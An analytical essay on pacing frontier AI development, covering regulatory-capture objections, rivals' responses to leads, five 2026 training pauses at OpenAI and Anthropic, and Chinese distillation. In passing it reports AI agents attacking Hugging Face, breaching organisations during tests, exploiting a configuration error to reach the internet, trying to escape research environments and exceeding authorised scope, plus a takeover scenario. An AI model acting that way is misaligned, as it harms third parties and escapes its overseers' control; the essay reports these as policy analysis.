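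In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes perplexity as one measure among several and thanks OpenAI for disclosing its figures despite the competitive disadvantage. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft's AI chief also thinks different labs' scores aren't directly comparable, and that Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a date. So far, perplexity is a candidate for measuring a threshold that nobody has set. It looks worse than the existing indexes for comparing two close rivals, but it could become more useful if developers agreed on a common test text that none of them had trained on.

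### Do such rules protect incumbents?

The most common political objection is that leading companies want rules that would keep competitors out. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he compared federal testing of models to queuing at the Department of Motor Vehicles, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, argues that frontier labs can afford enough lawyers to write the rules and then shut others out. He also says Amodei has no plan for keeping regulators in check.

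Karpf makes a more sympathetic version of the argument. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, and he allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine. But he doesn't think the head of the company that is winning should set the industry's pace.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has supported only rules that apply "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". A critic quoted by Hot Air disputes this, citing draft legislation that Anthropic circulated in Congress. The draft defines a frontier model as one trained with at least 10^25 operations, while California and New York use 10^26 and today's largest models take about 10^27. If these figures are right, the bill would cover models trained with a hundredth of the computation used at the frontier. That is a good reason to raise the threshold, but it doesn't show why Anthropic chose a low one, which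 the EU had already used.

In another reply, summarised by UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok says that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas the debate about AI is public and much of the public distrusts the industry. This makes capture harder but does not rule it out, because officials would set the thresholds and licences after public attention had moved on.

The objection is stronger for audits and embedded evaluators than for the waiting period. Audits and evaluators have fixed costs, which weigh most on small companies. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would absorb half the revenue of a company with $100 million in revenue and 0.1 per cent for one with $50 billion. Anthropic's version of the waiting period applies only to a model that advances the frontier, so companies behind the frontier would not have to wait while catching up, and the leaders'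 advantage would shrink. This effect would disappear if a law instead compared each new model with the same company's previous one.

Caps on capability would also hold back the leaders first. Companies behind them could keep improving until they reached the same cap, so the caps would erode the incumbents' lead rather than entrench it. But several developers would then have nearly equal systems when the regulator raised the cap and the race restarted, which is the most dangerous position if a small lead is decisive.

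## What rivals did when a developer led or paused

In 2026 the leading AI companies kept overtaking each other, and several of them paused parts of their work. Their rivals' responses are the closest thing to field evidence on whether a lead deters competitors and whether restraint spreads. This evidence is observational, since the companies that led or paused weren't chosen at random, and their rivals were also reacting to security breaches, tighter export controls and their own shortages of chips.

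### Entry despite other companies' leads

By September, OpenAI and Anthropic were so far ahead that Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thought others would struggle to catch up. Most rivals still increased their spending rather than cutting it or leaving, which suggests the lead did not deter them. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Elon Musk's xAI raised $20 billion in one round to speed up its infrastructure and AI development. Meta, whose Llama models had fallen behind, replaced them with a new family called Muse. By November, Meta ranked above every Chinese developer on Artificial Analysis's index, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

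Chinese developers also kept releasing models. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* lists Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, and GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding software vulnerabilities and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8 per cent. Nobody had independently verified the result, which comes from a single test.

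China's six leading AI companies stay in the race even though, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, they together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Second place in AI has evidently been worth something, either in sales or in the hope of a later win, unlike second place in the simplest patent races.

A lead can also attract entrants by showing what works. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a source who said that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT in 2022. That is one anonymous opinion, but it fits the general pattern the article describes, with Chinese equivalents appearing roughly four to six months after a new American model. The American atomic bomb had a similar effect on the Soviet programme.

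A developer that stops copying its rivals may be trying to overtake them. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned the company's AI division from training on the output of other companies' models. One report attributed the ban to fear of the White House. According to another, Zhang thought that copying Claude would let ByteDance keep catching up but make it hard to get ahead.

Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence leads other developers to race too. The record of what rivals did is consistent with this, but it can't show how fast they would have gone without Anthropic.

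The clearest case of scaling back in 2026 was at Zhipu. The company reportedly pushed back its releases in November because it had lost access to advanced chips, after the United States tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies. The delay was an effect of export controls and would presumably have happened whatever the size of the American lead.

Some startups withdrew earlier. Inflection AI, for example, had trained its own large models but turned to selling AI services to businesses in 2024, after Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff. Like the damselflies that gave up, it may have recognised a stronger rival or run short of resources. The record omits startups that saw the leaders' budgets and never entered, so it understates deterrence.

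The leads in 2026 were also small compared with those in the models. A company that is six months behind and can learn from the leader's products has no reason to think it can't catch up. The evidence from 2026 therefore counts against the idea that a lead of a few months deters well-funded rivals, but it doesn't show whether a lead of several years would.

### Five decisions to hold back

In July, before any of the pauses, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. The 1,171 signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

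Companies did nevertheless hold back alone, if only briefly.

| Made public | Company | What it held back | Reason or occasion | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, including its largest planned run | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's possible cyber capabilities | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training | Followed breaches during its own evaluations | Several weeks |
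| Late September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | A research model had reached the internet | 11 days |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | No date given |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | Precaution | At least six weeks |

In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI then halted some reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward its successes. It also had early evidence that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's framework.

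The halt disrupted OpenAI's work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that meeting the new security standards had caused significant costs and delays, and that many workloads stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to safer environments. New monitoring also permanently added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. A rival without such monitoring could use that computing power for research.

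Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. No rival is known to have stopped its own training in response to OpenAI's pause. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the pause with Meta's approach. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September.

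By then, Anthropic had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had reason to do so regardless of what OpenAI did, because it had disclosed in July that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. The pause therefore does not show that restraint spread from one company to another.

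OpenAI's second pause began around 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Teams of AI agents then tried to break out of OpenAI's research environments and found previously unknown flaws. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

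Rivals could see little of this as it happened. OpenAI announced August's two-week halt in the past tense, so it may have been nearly over by then. News of the September pause came out within about a week, but OpenAI did not disclose until 23 October that training had restarted, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. For 22 days after the restart, twice the length of the pause, a rival relying on public statements would have thought training was still paused. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need to learn of a rival's moves soon enough to respond, which was hardly possible here.

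In late September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. This delayed OpenAI only briefly, since GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

### Agreement in words

Altman raised the idea of a joint pause before Anthropic did. At a staff meeting reported on 11 September, he discussed coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival companies. Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement might be difficult.

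The next day, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that a more capable but no better aligned swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed independent evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then a global effort. The evaluators were the only step Anthropic committed to on its own.

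Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Outlook India points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and that Musk did not commit to any specific policy.

Two days later Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would stay rapid. In The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he also says that companies needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before they start. OpenAI had begun to write a safety case, an argument that a system is acceptably safe, before any large RL run that it expected to make a model much more capable. Of all the replies to the essay, this comes closest to a change in how a company trains its models, but OpenAI did not make the practice conditional on what rivals do.

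Mark Zuckerberg rejected calls for an industry slowdown on 15 September. He argued that companies already have commercial and legal reasons to slow down when safety requires it, because customers won't want agents that ignore their instructions and companies are liable for harm. In a post quoted in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026), he said Meta had delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security, and had not asked anyone else to wait. He also said Meta had committed to using most of its computing power for products rather than for a race to self-improving AI.

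Meta's delay shows that a company that isn't leading will sometimes hold a product back. But it only weakly supports Zuckerberg's broader argument, because liability and customers' preferences mainly discourage harm to people who use a product or can sue over it. They do little about disasters that would harm everyone, or about systems a company uses only internally.

On 29 September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police" through internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei writes that it recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and Meta signed it two weeks after rejecting a coordinated slowdown, which suggests that it did not require one. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September.

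### Anthropic's six-week delay

The delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November is the most informative of the five, because the company says no incident prompted it. Anthropic moved the start of its next pre-training run from November to January. Pre-training is the long, expensive first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if safety and security had not improved enough by January.

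UA.News reports that dozens of Anthropic engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Anthropic had also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and begun to train sensitive models on isolated computers. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei admits they will make up for part of the delay. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited the internal use of one of them.

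Six weeks matters when leading American companies are often only a few months apart, as Amodei points out in Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?*. The median lead on Epoch AI's index has lasted about seven weeks. Anthropic led Artificial Analysis's index when it announced the delay, so it was giving up some of its lead.

OpenAI answered within hours by proposing limits on superintelligence, but did not announce a pause of its own. It said its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit. A few days of public statements are not enough to tell whether OpenAI or anyone else has changed its training plans, since a rival training faster to exploit the delay would have no reason to announce it.

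### Why launches are weak evidence

A product launch follows months of training and testing, so it is weak evidence against these promises, though critics usually cite launches. A Washington Post report, cited in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models after the calls to slow down. Gemini 4 Argon appeared about ten days after OpenAI's September pause began, far too soon for Google to have built it in response. OpenAI also launched its own GPT-6 Astra only 16 days after announcing its August halt.

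Launches are also so frequent that one will follow almost any pause. Suppose five rivals each release a model every 14 weeks, at unrelated times. Even if none of them reacts to a pause, the chance that at least one will release a model is 54 per cent within two weeks and 94 per cent within six.

A gap between launches doesn't prove restraint either. A company may train at full speed without releasing the result, or delay a product because it lacks the computing power to serve customers. Siddiqui reports that in September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because Astra was using so much capacity. For this reason, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing by when developers build systems above a given capability, not by when they release them.

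A response of this size would not show up in benchmark scores. If the frontier advances by 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a complete six-week stop sets a company back 1.7 points, and an 11-day stop sets it back less than half a point. If a rival's scores before and after each pause have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, it would take about 24 observations for the effect of a full six-week stop by rivals to reach two standard errors. Developers have decided to hold back five times, mostly for much less than six weeks.

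### Why the pauses do not test a parity rule

OpenAI stopped in August and September because its systems had broken out of their limits or might be too dangerous, and it resumed once it had repaired its defences. Whether it was ahead of or behind its rivals played no part in these decisions.

Pauses after incidents could in principle still show how rivals respond to a pause, since a breach at one company has little to do with how strong its rivals are. But rivals also learn about the breach. Amodei wrote in September that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. A rival that slowed down afterwards might have done so even if OpenAI had carried on, because the attack had alerted it to the danger.

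Anthropic's delay avoids that problem but still doesn't test a parity rule. A safety and security standard triggered the delay, so it resembles a threshold policy. Anthropic was also ahead at the time, and a parity rule would have let a clear leader continue. The delay fits Roussel and colleagues' model, in which a state that is ahead has the most reason to pause, although one company's decision could have many other causes. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion when it went public 11 days earlier, and some readers had already suspected that its September essay was marketing for the share sale.

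### Would Chinese developers slow down?

The most common argument against an American slowdown is that China would not join it. Zuckerberg has said that delaying American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models race ahead, according to Business Today's *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg says AI labs don’t need to slow down*. Others accept a slowdown if the American lead is large enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large it would have to be and found no clear answer except that more was better. If the required lead grows whenever the actual lead does, no lead will ever be large enough to allow a slowdown.

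ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work, about twice as far as they are now. Most of the difference comes from IFP's calculation that they make up about 6.5 months through distillation, which means training on the output of a stronger model.

ChinaTalk estimates that the total benefit of following is slightly larger, because Chinese developers can also follow in other ways, including theft. It calls this "drafting", the cycling term for saving energy by riding behind the leader.

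ChinaTalk then considers two ways of slowing down. In the first, the United States limits the computing power that companies use for research, or their use of AI to automate that research. Because a lead grows only with the logarithm of computing power, if American companies gave up half of theirs, their computing advantage would fall from 16-fold to 8-fold, but their lead would fall only from 13 months to just under 10. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it.

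In the second scenario, companies continue to build models but test them longer before release. If they hold each model for another six months, Chinese developers wait six more months for something to copy, so the true gap stays about the same or widens. ChinaTalk doesn't count this as pacing, because capabilities inside the companies would grow as fast as before.

A simple calculation shows how drafting could slow Chinese developers even if they never decided to slow down. Suppose they would advance at 60 per cent of the initial American pace on their own, and that drafting adds the other 40 per cent when they are seven months behind and proportionally less as the gap shrinks. If American developers slow by 20 per cent, the gap narrows to 3.5 months and stays there, because Chinese developers then have half as much to copy and advance at the same pace as the Americans. If American developers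 slow by more than 40 per cent, China eventually takes the lead. The 60 per cent is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure.

ChinaTalk acknowledges that evidence on distillation is scarce and that other estimates vary a good deal. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, they will widen the American lead, but Chinese developers will also slow down less when American ones do. 80,000 Hours also argues that China needs American inputs to keep up, but it uses the same 16-fold figure for computing power and a similar lag, so it is not independent confirmation.

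The Chinese government might also decide to slow its companies down. It responded dismissively in public to Amodei's September essay, and the state newspaper China Daily called the proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". In the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer says China takes the risks of AI seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. In 2023, Chinese companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote rules for generative AI, according to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment in ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*. Beijing can therefore impose a delay, but it imposed that one for domestic reasons, not in return for American restraint.

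### Data that would reveal a response

To tell whether companies responded to a rival's pause, researchers would need to know when each company's large training runs started and stopped, and how much computing power the runs used each week. They would also need the schedule each company had before it learned of the pause, because without it any change would look like ordinary planning. If a company delayed a run from March to May, that would be evidence that it was matching its rival's restraint. Moving a run earlier would suggest that it was trying to exploit the pause.

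Companies would also have to record why they changed a schedule and when they heard about the pause. Otherwise a delay caused by a lack of chips, like Zhipu's, could be mistaken for restraint. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI could collect this information if their access extends to training plans, and publish only the size and direction of any change. They would not cover Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

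Testing a parity rule would also require a developer to announce in advance how close a rival must come before it stops, and then stop when a rival gets that close. Researchers could then compare how rivals at about the same level reacted with how rivals further behind did. If a laggard kept training, that would not mean the rule had failed, because Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy calls for laggards to keep training.
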